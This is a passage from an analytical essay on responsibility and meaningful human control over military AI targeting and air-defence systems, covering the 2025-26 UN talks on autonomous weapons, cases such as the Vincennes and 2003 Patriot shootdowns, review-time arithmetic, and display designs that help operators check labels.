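But mission command depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem. Hepworth and colleagues mark several of its principles as only partly applicable to machines. A human subordinate told to destroy rockets might wonder why grain lorries kept arriving at a rocket store, whereas the officer's software had only a number and a label. A commander who doesn't know that the records are unreliable can't set sensible limits either, so changing the word doesn't solve the problem of missing knowledge.

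### Is anyone responsible for the grain workers?

A responsibility gap occurs when someone should be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, because neither their makers nor their operators can fully predict what the machines will do. Robert Sparrow applied the concern to autonomous weapons in 2007.

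With decision support, there may be a responsibility gap even though a person gives the order. Everyone involved in the strike on warehouse 41 might have an excuse. The clerk made a slip in a job that involved thousands of entries. The designer hid the records because security rules required it. The official who authorised the system had seen tests in which nearly all its labels were right. The commander was under attack and needed quick decisions. The officer reasonably trusted what she saw.

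If, and only if, all five excuses are good, nobody deserves much blame for deaths that a better-organised force would have avoided. The official's excuse fails if he knew that some records were wrong and that the approving officers couldn't see them, because he had asked people to check something while denying them the means to do so.

Hew thinks that when a commander loses her moral agency, her responsibility might pass to the people who designed, authorised or built the system. He knows of no established procedure for dividing it among them, and thinks it is an open question how to derive one from moral principles. He asks ethicists to set up a way of tracking the moral implications of design choices. For the port, this could be a file recording who left the underlying record off the approval screen, when and why. An inquiry could use the file to identify whom to question, but not to determine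 how much anyone was to blame.

Hew also considers it a gap in ethics that nobody can yet affirm moral agency, but this may be less of a problem than he suggests. Criminal courts generally presume that an adult is responsible and then consider excuses such as insanity or an honest mistake, rather than establishing that the defendant meets every possible condition of responsibility. If we treat commanders the same way, we need only a good list of reasons for denying moral agency, and Hew has supplied two. The presumption could be hard on a commander, though, because she may have to show what her screen left out to rebut it, and the armed forces hold the evidence.

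Talk of dividing responsibility can also mislead, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same act. If they push a car off a cliff together, neither can claim to have done only half. Likewise, an inquiry could find the official seriously at fault without first deciding how much to reduce the officer's blame. Preparing people in advance leaves even fewer excuses. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite proposals to train commanders properly and to make programmers aware of their own moral responsibility.

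Another answer is that whoever deploys a system always stays responsible. Under GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that guided the UN talks, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible "at all times" for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This settles who must answer for a strike but leaves open who deserves blame for it.

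The law separates these two questions in places. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some kinds of liability require little more than having caused the harm, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state could therefore compensate the grain workers' families without proving that anyone was at fault. Convicting the officer would require proving much more, and would be unfair if she had no way to know.

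### The nearest person

The officer may still end up in Elish's "moral crumple zone", taking the blame while the technological system's reputation stays intact. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel went out when the machinery received the signal to close a valve. Operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open.

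An inquiry into the port could make the same mistake about the officer. Her approval is recorded with her name and the time, and it came immediately before the missile was fired, while the decision to hide the records may be in the minutes of a meeting five years earlier. If investigators blame only her, the next officer will use the same screen, with the records still hidden.

Operators don't always take the blame. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, largely escaped it. And not every operator who complains of bad equipment is a scapegoat. If the officer had known that records for the port were often wrong, approving the strike would have been reckless, and the official's failings wouldn't excuse her.

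### What official texts require

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, refers to human "judgment" rather than "control". The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify and rank possible targets for the operator, so the directive covers some decision support inside weapon systems. A separate program that only draws up target lists isn't obviously a weapon system, so the directive may not cover it.

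The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Their group of government experts also moved away from "meaningful human control". The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under it, states would limit the targets, area, duration and number of attacks, provide understandable interfaces and training, and take measures against automation bias. According to the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, the chair had earlier moved the phrase from the part of the text on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons.

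*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, describes a helpful distinction Pakistan drew between judgement and control. Judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control means being able to act on that judgement by starting, stopping or changing an attack. By these definitions the officer had control, since she could have refused the strike, but her judgement was wrong.

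The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. It uses the phrase "control and human judgment". Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that had resisted this word order, because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", which might then be left to a machine. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct human control.

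The final text also dropped several safeguards from the June draft. One would have required states to be able to predict, trace and explain what a weapon does. Russia, India and Israel objected that these terms were unclear, although a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions. The delegate defined traceability as recording and keeping a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them. An inquiry into warehouse 41 would depend on such records. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's chair stressed that the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

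Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. But at the convention's review conference, which ended on November 21, states agreed only to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, after some of them had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. Support is broader in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons this autumn, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA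 resolution on autonomous weapons*.

All of these UN texts concern autonomous weapons. The September definition covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A system that waits for an officer's approval seems to fall outside that definition.

The boundary is less clear for software that serves several weapons. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which left out a military weather station, because a missile battery can fire without the station's data. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari thinks that sensors and analysis tools might now count as parts of an autonomous weapon just because they can supply one with data. If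 the officer's software could also send targets straight to a drone that attacks by itself, states might have to review the software as part of a weapon. The group's chair thinks the new wording means the same as the old.

*Responsible by Design* (2025) is the broadest of the recent texts. It is the report of an expert commission that grew out of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, and it covers military AI in general, including decision support. It recommends that armed forces build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and keep people responsible throughout the system's life.

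| Text | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense policy | Only as part of a weapon system |
| UN experts' report, September 2026 | Agreed by consensus, not a treaty | Not if a person must approve, except perhaps shared components |
| Review conference decision, November 2026 | Two more years of talks, legal force undecided | No, it concerns autonomous weapons |
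| REAIM commission's report | Advice to governments and others | Yes |

The UN definition would therefore cover software that chose warehouse 41 and fired by itself. It probably would not cover software that asked the officer first, even though she had no means of catching the error. The existing laws of war apply in both cases. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The officer could do very little to verify the target because she couldn't open the record, but the duty also applies to the planners, some of whom may have been able to open it.

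## Arguments for keeping operators in the loop or on the loop

A person's approval may be worth having for most strikes, even though the officer in the loop approved the one on warehouse 41 that killed the grain workers. Some people want to require human approval for every attack. Others would let a system act while a supervisor watches, or set its limits beforehand and let it work alone.

### The case for approving each attack

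The argument for keeping a human in the loop runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can catch errors that the software misses.
2. A person can supply context that the software lacks.
3. A person can take responsibility for the attack.
4. Killing someone is a decision that needs reasons, and a person can weigh them.
5. Requiring a person's approval before each attack secures these benefits.
6. So armed forces should require it.

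People can catch a machine's errors partly because they make different ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention vision systems that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles when researchers tested them with deceptive images. Almost anyone who looked at the pictures would notice these errors. Software that makes fewer mistakes than people on average could therefore still do better with a person checking it. But the person checking also makes mistakes, and can't catch errors like these without seeing the image as well as the software's label.

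Both sides of the debate accept the need for context. Even Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to his critics, accepts that some situations require human judgement. His example is two boys playing with toy guns. A soldier watching them might recognise the game at once. An officer in another country who receives only coordinates and the words "two armed males" cannot see that they are playing, however much she knows about children.

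The argument from responsibility has a similar limit, because an operator who approves a strike can properly answer for it only if she could have known better. Otherwise, her approval mainly gives investigators the name of someone who authorized the strike.

The demand for reasons doesn't depend on whether people make fewer mistakes. Heller uses "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is there, to show that a soldier's intention can be quite far removed from the particular people he hits. Schwarz and Renic, two of the critics Heller is answering, reply that the soldier still understands what a human target is and what it means to kill one, and that a machine can't.

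Soldiers in general seem to understand what it means to kill, but an operator with that understanding may still approve a strike without having thought about that specific killing. If an inquiry asks her why she approved a strike on a particular man, and she can answer only that the system recommended him, then she had no reasons to weigh, even though she was capable of weighing them.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that approval secures the other benefits, and Hew's account of conversion gives reason to doubt that claim. Being in the loop lets the approver object, but it doesn't give her the understanding or evidence she needs to do so.

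Witnesses raised a similar doubt before Congress on September 16, 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They apparently spoke at the hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026). The hearing was held by the commission, a body of the House of Representatives, and its five witnesses included staff of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch.

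Three members of the House introduced a bill on human control of autonomous weapons in July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever the US military intentionally uses an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to kill. Because of the word "or", the bill seems to allow a supervisor on the loop as well as an approver in it. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), says that no machine should have the power to decide by itself to kill a human being.

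The bill would also make commanders verify AI-generated targets using a source that isn't AI. This is the more promising requirement because it could give the approver evidence as well as a veto. But a non-AI source can also be wrong. If a commander had checked an AI-generated list against the outdated entry for the Minab school, the two would have matched, and the check might have met the requirement.

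### How long does an approval take?

Approval can become a formality if operators don't have time to do more than approve. Suppose 20 people review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, working without pause. That gives them 480 hours in total, or about 29 minutes of one person's time per target. If two people have to review every target, each has about 14 minutes for it.

Nobody reviews targets well for 24 hours without a break, and if the 20 people each work an eight-hour shift, the 29 minutes fall to less than ten. Other published figures imply much shorter reviews. Schwarz and Renic cite an account of people approving as many as 80 targets in an hour. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an estimate that small army teams could make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

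| Workload | One person's time for each target or decision |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours, 20 people | 29 minutes |
| The same, with two people reviewing each target | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 targets, 20 people working eight hours each | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour, if the team has 20 people | 72 seconds |
| 80 targets in an hour, one person | 45 seconds |

A reviewer with 29 minutes could find a recent photograph of a building and compare it with the file, while one with 45 seconds could only read the file. A targeting cell of 2,000 people, like the one from 2003 that Maven's users matched with about 20 people, could have spent 48 person-hours on each of the 1,000 targets. Most of that time would go into finding targets and preparing files, so the comparison overstates how much checking the larger cell would do. Still, some errors are found only when someone spends several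 hours on a file.

The average time per target can be misleading because some targets need more time than others. A tank in open desert might take ten seconds, leaving more time for a building in a city. But someone has to decide which targets are difficult before anyone has looked at them closely. The Minab school may well have seemed easy because it didn't move and had been in the database for years.

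Reports from recent wars suggest that operators have sometimes approved AI recommendations as a formality. Just Security cites reporting that Israeli operators often treated the recommendations of Lavender, a targeting system, as if they were human decisions. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's finding that some staff at US Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, think policymakers have neglected such tools because of a "flawed presumption" that software preserves human judgement if it only shapes the use of force. They add that people under time pressure struggle to verify the software's recommendations independently.

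Human approval can still be useful despite these problems. A commander can usually hire more reviewers or strike fewer targets in a day when the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow, but she doesn't have that choice when a target is flying towards her.

### When there is no time to approve

A missile that travels at 850 metres a second and first appears on radar 30 kilometres away will arrive in about 35 seconds, but the crew has less time than that to decide whether to fire. Suppose the radar needs five seconds to establish a track, and the ship has to hit the missile at least five kilometres out. The missile will reach that point 29 seconds after detection. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second takes five seconds to get there, so the crew has to launch it by the 24th second, which leaves 19 seconds to decide once the radar has a track. To leave time for a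 second shot, the crew might have to hit the missile at 12 kilometres, which would leave about four seconds to decide.

The best argument for putting a human on the loop, rather than in it, is speed. According to POST, the British Parliament's science office, automatic air-defence systems react faster than a human operator and have been in use for more than 20 years. It cites an estimate that 89 countries have them. Britain operates Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range.

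The argument is stronger when there are many targets. If 20 missiles arrive together, an operator with 19 seconds to approve has less than a second for each, and her approval would only add delay.

A supervisor may also notice what an approver misses, because she watches the whole situation. Near Tehran, for example, watching several departures might have revealed that the radar was misaligned, whereas a single track looked like a plausible threat.

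However, a supervisor has the same 19 seconds to catch a mistake as an approver. If she does nothing, the ship fires, whereas it would hold its fire without an approver's consent.

Whether a ship's defence system should need an operator's approval to fire, or should fire unless the operator stops it, depends on how many of its targets are missiles and how many are airliners it has mislabelled as missiles. Suppose the operator responds too late in one case out of five and is always right when she responds in time. If 50 missiles attack and the system has mislabelled one nearby airliner, requiring approval would leave about ten missiles unopposed. Under supervision, the system would engage all 50 missiles, with a one-in-five chance of also firing at the airliner. If there are instead one missile and five mislabelled airliners, requiring approval would leave a one-in-five chance that the missile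 goes unopposed, while supervision would lead the ship to fire at one airliner on average.

Real supervisors probably do worse than one in five, because mistakes are rare and watching for rare events is tiring. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War, people who watched a pointer for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half-hour. A supervisor also has to understand the situation before she can decide whether to interrupt. An approver who has followed a contact from the start already understands the situation, but a supervisor may have been looking at something else when the system selected the contact.

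Air defence may also be a poor guide to other uses. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy because AI handles information faster than any human team can. But it warns that developers want to move trained software from narrow air-defence roles into cities and ground operations, where its behaviour is harder to predict. Supervisors would also have more to keep track of, because a street changes in more ways than the sky does.

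### Patriot batteries in 2003

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examine decades of automation in air defence. They argue that operators have ended up with a role that is small but extremely hard. Operators mostly watch, then have seconds to judge whether the system is right. To do so, they would need to understand how it reached its output, know what is happening outside and have time to think, and they often lack all three. The cases include the Vincennes, Flight 752 and the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

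On March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew interrogated the aircraft's transponder, got no reply, and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery also lacked its own data links to the wider network. The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

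On April 2, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, and it fired when an officer ordered the launchers made ready.

Neither arrangement prevented a mistake. The crew that shot down the Tornado were in the loop and could have refused to fire, but their evidence supported the label. The other crew could have kept the launchers on standby, but may not have realised that readying them amounted to an order to fire.

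In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the batteries had faced nine ballistic missiles. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews were using it among many friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

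These incidents are good evidence that supervision can fail but weaker evidence of how often it does, because Bode and Watts studied disasters. When a supervisor cancels a wrong engagement in time, there is rarely an official inquiry.

### Limits set before launch

If approvers have too little time and supervisors lose track, a commander might do better to concentrate on decisions she can make beforehand. Wood (2026) defends off-the-loop weapons on this basis in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. He argues that she controls such a weapon if she limits where and against what it may be used, and if its deployment depends on a definite human decision. He also points out that people in or on the loop may not understand the machine or the situation well enough to control the weapon.

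Wood illustrates the argument with a thermostat that uses sensors and machine learning to keep his office feeling like 72°F (22°C) to him. He can change the setting only early in the morning. One day, a colleague whose medical condition makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to visit, but Wood wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. Wood says the thermostat was under his control all along, and that he failed his colleague by forgetting to allow for the visit.

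Schwarz and Renic, writing about Heller, reject this kind of reasoning. They doubt that setting up a system whose specific actions nobody can know in advance is the same as deciding to kill at that moment.

Much depends on how long the earlier decision applies and over what area. Wood's thermostat seems harmless mainly because little changes in an office between morning and afternoon. A commander who sends a weapon to attack warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for the next ten minutes has a fair idea of what it will find. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts for enemy radars, can circle over an area for up to nine hours. If it searches near a town, people may gather beside a radar long after the commander last looked at the map, and even if she learns of this, she can't stop the attack if the weapon can't be recalled.

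Limits on the area, time and type of target work best when they are tight. A commander can narrow them until she is confident about everything inside them. In a busy city, limits that tight might leave the weapon with no targets.

### Heller and his critics

Heller would instead allow a state to use an autonomous weapon in a particular situation only if the state can show that the weapon would comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers would. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but may take decades to meet it in dense cities, if they ever do.

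Heller bases his doubts about people on psychological research into bias and emotion. In his reply to his critics, he adds that training can't fully prepare soldiers for the fear they will feel in combat, because an exercise can't make them fear for their lives in the same way. A machine feels no fear, and it can train on far more situations because it doesn't need to eat or sleep. Heller also argues that the laws of war mostly depend on visible signs, such as a uniform or a white flag, so soldiers seldom have to judge intent, which people do badly.

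Schwarz and Renic criticise his evidence about machines. His figure of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects came from a company's own material. Another figure came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. They call the belief that machines will morally outperform people in war "an article of faith", and they want to compare flawed soldiers with the flawed systems that armies actually use.

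This is a good objection to optimistic forecasts but a weaker one to Heller's test. Heller agrees that companies exaggerate, and his own rule forbids the weapon if the evidence is as poor as Schwarz and Renic say.

They also reject comparing machines with soldiers, because people made the laws of war for people, and only a human being can grasp what killing means. Heller replies by asking what the moral argument against a machine would be if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. I find this hard to answer, given the additional civilians who would die if soldiers were used instead. But someone who accepts his point can still think that a killing is worse in one respect if nobody weighed the reasons for it, and that this matters when the numbers of civilian deaths are close.

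Heller's critic Marta Bo points out that comparing error rates is difficult without statistics on human targeting errors. Heller answers that psychologists have found ways to study decisions under pressure, and that we know how accurately soldiers shoot. He admits that no experiment fully reproduces combat. We also couldn't infer from shooting accuracy how often an officer picks the wrong building.

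With decision-support systems, another option is for a person and a machine to work together. If a soldier alone would misjudge 6 buildings in 100 and the software alone would misjudge 4, Heller's comparison favours the software. A reviewer with recent photographs might reduce the software's errors from 4 to 1. If she has only 45 seconds and the software's own file, she may not correct any of them.

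### Matching control to the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini think the search for one correct arrangement is a mistake. They propose rules that tie the level of control to what a weapon does and where it does it. The levels come from a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the person does | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considers and selects the target, then starts the attack | In |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that the software proposes | In |
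| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that the software has selected | In |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the attack | On |
| 5 | Takes no part after activation | Off |

The scale distinguishes between arrangements that are all called "in the loop." The officer at the river port was at level 3. At level 2, she would have had several buildings to compare.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require one of the higher levels of control by default, because people know little about what autonomous weapons will do in unfamiliar conditions. States could agree on exceptions for a specific weapon and a specific use, as long as the person can still stop malfunctions, answer for the attack and act as a moral agent. They consider systems that shoot down incoming rockets, such as Israel's Iron Dome, less troubling than the Harpy.

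This approach suits the time available for each decision, since it could allow an exception for the missile 35 seconds away but not for the building in a database. But exceptions need careful wording. Patriot is also designed to shoot down missiles and hostile aircraft, so a rule based only on its purpose would have allowed automatic fire in 2003. A rule based on the setting as well could have required approval whenever friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles.

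Their plan also depends on states agreeing, but at November's review conference they agreed only to keep talking for two years. In the meantime, a government could adopt the same rules for its own forces.

### Britain's plans

Britain's official wording allows rules of this kind but does not include them. In its 2022 policy, Britain promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets. In a 2024 publication, the Ministry of Defence called for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Neither phrase specifies whether an officer must approve an attack or only watch it.

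Some officials are pushing to loosen the policy and make human involvement optional because drone warfare has changed so fast, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026). Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper that "there must be a human in the loop", but indicated that machines might make targeting decisions in exceptional circumstances. Britain has since changed its prime minister and defence secretary (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026), so his remarks may not reflect the current position. Cole and Wilkinson write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that the new government has strengthened its commitment to military AI.

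The largest project is the Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. POST describes one of the ministry's hypothetical examples, in which a Royal Navy ship detects drones heading for a British base on an island and destroys some of them. Data on the rest goes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat.

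Approval is realistic in that example because a drone flying at 50 metres a second takes ten minutes to cover 30 kilometres, compared with 35 seconds for the missile. However, the Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) tells suppliers to "assume automation; prove trust" and to design for operations at machine speed, with explanations and permanent audit trails. An audit trail helps an inquiry find out what happened, but it doesn't give the person deciding more time.

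*Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the seamless connection of every sensor, decider and weapon as more a vision than an operational reality. According to UK Defence Journal, what appears to be the same study warns that aiming for a set number of targets in a set time risks cutting out human judgement. Such a quota would also fix reviewers' time in advance, however difficult the cases turned out to be.

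If ministers want machines to decide in exceptional circumstances, Heller's test would require them to show that the machines make no more unlawful mistakes than British officers do. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry would have little to compare the machines with.

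## Designing systems that let operators work with meaning

An officer with ten minutes to approve a target can use that time well only if her system gives her something to check. Hew derives two requirements for designers from his two conditions for moral agency. A system that turns what one person means into symbols should help the next person recover that meaning. It should also let commanders check that their sensors work and that their crews are using the sensors correctly.

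Hew proposes recording such choices in a "Moral View". Engineers describe a large defence system through several views, each covering one aspect, such as which parts exchange data. Ergonomists, who study how people work with equipment, added Human Views to trace how a design affects its users. A Moral View would trace the design's moral consequences. Hew proposes two entries for it: sensors that infer objects but give nobody a way to validate them, and points where the system turns meaning into symbols.

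He doesn't say what a Moral View should look like, but his discussion of how to divide responsibility mentions two differences between people that would make useful columns. One is which parts of the system each person can inspect or change, and the other is how often each person can intervene in a given time. The row for a ship's captain might show that she can look up a track's altitude whenever she likes, but can't see which patch of sky the transponder equipment is interrogating. Whoever approves the design would then know that she depends on one sailor for that information.

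Hew claims only to have identified a hazard, and he calls proving that any measure removes it "another, quite separate matter".

### Predictions and stories

Hew wants designers to aim for a high level of situation awareness, as the engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1995. At the first of her three levels, an operator perceives what is there, such as a track at 7,000 feet. At the second, the operator understands what it means, perhaps that an aircraft is climbing away from an airport along a civil air route. At the third, the operator predicts what will happen next, such as the aircraft continuing to climb and passing overhead.

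Predicting what a contact will do gives a captain a way to discover her own mistakes. If she thinks it is diving to attack and it is higher ten seconds later, her picture of the situation is wrong. Prediction doesn't prove understanding, though, because software can extend a track's course without understanding what an aircraft is.

Klein's experts do something similar when they reject a label because they can't build a plausible story around it. But a false story can also be plausible, as it was to the operator who shot down Flight 752, so a display should also highlight facts that don't fit the story.

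### The Navy's display

The US Navy tried to build such a display after the Vincennes disaster, in a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that captains and their tactical action officers compared events with ones they had met before in 87% of the exchanges they used to assess a situation. They built a new explanation in only 12%. In 94% of cases, they chose what to do by recognising a tactic that suited the rules of engagement.

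Comparing an aircraft with others you have known draws on experience, as the driver's braking for a child does, and is different from matching shapes. So these figures don't show that officers mostly follow rules, though they may seem to. They suggest that a display that required a full story about every contact would suit officers badly.

In the Navy's tests of its existing equipment, officers made mistakes much like those on the Vincennes. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one contact's past actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later, and others judged a contact by old, unrelated intelligence.

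The prototype display used data that ships already had and left the decisions to the officers. It included:

- an arrow showing whether a contact was climbing, level or descending
- a side view that replayed the contact's height and distance from the ship over time
- alerts marked with their age, because officers wanted to know how old an alert was
- a list of the evidence for and against the current assessment, with the assumptions behind it

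The last of these came closest to what Klein and Hew recommend. To treat a contact as a threat, for instance, an officer may have to assume that it is carrying a weapon. Once she sees that assumption written down, she might send a friendly aircraft to check.

Eight expert Navy teams tested a slightly earlier version in a simulator. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios, with many ambiguous contacts and little time. They used only their usual displays in two scenarios and added the prototype in the other two, in an order that varied between teams. With the prototype, they talked significantly less to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the new display 66% of the time.

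This is better evidence than most in this field, because the participants were experienced and the experiment compared each team with itself. But there were only eight teams, and Morrison and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the display's parts. Less talk might also mean that team members were checking each other less, though the earlier identifications suggest that they had less need to ask. None of the three measures counted how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, the mistake that led to the programme.

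The designers dropped one part of the display, which used coloured squares to show how closely a contact fitted a template for known threats, because the officers neither liked it nor used it as intended. It was also the part most like the cards in Searle's room, since an officer could respond to the colours without thinking about the aircraft.

### Giving the question to someone with time

A good display is of little use to an operator who is too busy to look at it. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) argue that control is meaningful only if people have enough attention for it and the system behaves predictably enough. They describe several "patterns" for dividing the work.

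In the simplest arrangement, one person who understands the situation directs the machine as events happen. When that is too much for one person, a team shares the work. Each member can know only part of the situation, as long as the team as a whole knows all of it and its members talk to each other. In a Reaper drone crew, for example, a pilot and a sensor operator work in one place and stay in contact with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst.

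Other patterns apply when nobody can intervene in time. A person can give the machine exact instructions beforehand, but she then has to anticipate what it will encounter. In one example, she plans a drone's route over a village to avoid its sacred buildings. If a funeral procession she didn't anticipate crosses the route, she may have lost meaningful control. She can also give the machine only a goal, but then she has to understand how it turns goals into actions, as a driver knows that a navigation system will keep to the roads.

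van Diggelen and colleagues also think situation awareness should include moral facts, such as who would be affected by each possible action and how those people would regard it. This is a useful addition to Endsley's levels. A captain could perceive a track, understand its course and predict its path correctly without once thinking about passengers.

Designers could use these patterns to send a moral question to someone with the time and information to answer it. Suppose a ship's software assigned every contact that had taken off from a civil airport to one officer with no other contacts to watch. She would have the flight plans and a radio, and the captain would have to hear from her before firing, unless a deadline passed first. On the Vincennes, that officer would have had the job of following up the suggestion that the contact was an airliner, which Captain Rogers heard but only acknowledged.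 The arrangement would occupy an experienced officer, though, and the deadline would have to be short enough to leave time to stop a real attack.

Strikes on buildings allow much more time. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes military experts who say reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Target vetting, a separate process that checks the intelligence behind a target, is optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that it is unclear whether anyone began vetting before the Minab strike. Making vetting compulsory for buildings would be the simplest way to send the question to someone with time to consider it.

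### Labels with a history

Most operators see a label without learning where it came from. A display could show who applied the label, what evidence they used, how old that evidence was and when somebody last checked it. No published experiment seems to have tested such a display with military targets, though the Navy's alerts, which are marked with their age, are similar.

The "F-14" label on the Vincennes is a good candidate for a note about its source. If the label had carried the note "from one reply on a separate indicator, not recorded by the main system", the captain's adviser would have had a reason to ask about it. The other measures would have affected the reused track number and the Minab entry quite differently.

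| Measure | Track number 4474 | The Minab entry |
|---|---|---|
| Side view of height and distance | Would have shown the descending aircraft 110 miles away, not 20 | No use |
| Source and date beside the label | Could have warned that the number now belonged to another aircraft | Could have shown that the evidence was years old |
| Reviewer with time to spare | Little use within four minutes | Could have compared the site with a recent image |
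| Links between records | A link between ships was the reason the number changed | Would have brought the analyst's note to the planners |
| Moral View | Could have listed the silent reuse of numbers | Could have listed the missing link |

Links can cause mistakes as well as prevent them. When software merges two records, it should alert anyone still using the old name.

Dates can mislead too. According to The Decoder, reviewers looked at the Minab building several times and nobody updated the database. If each review had renewed a "last checked" date, the screen would have shown a recent check beside a false label. The age of the evidence would have been more informative, because the images were reportedly seven years old. A display needs to show both the date of the last check and the date of the evidence, so that an officer can tell whether a recent check relied on old images.

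Old dates might be so common that officers would stop noticing them. In the mid-2010s, some American target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Dates would still help analysts decide which records to update first. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all of their records before the attack on Iran. They could have started with the oldest entries for buildings in towns.

The Minab case also suggests a limit to the Moral View. An analyst recorded the changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the main target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Officials therefore had a written warning, but the problems continued. A Moral View would need to assign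 each hazard to a named person with the authority and money to fix it.

### What Central Command changed

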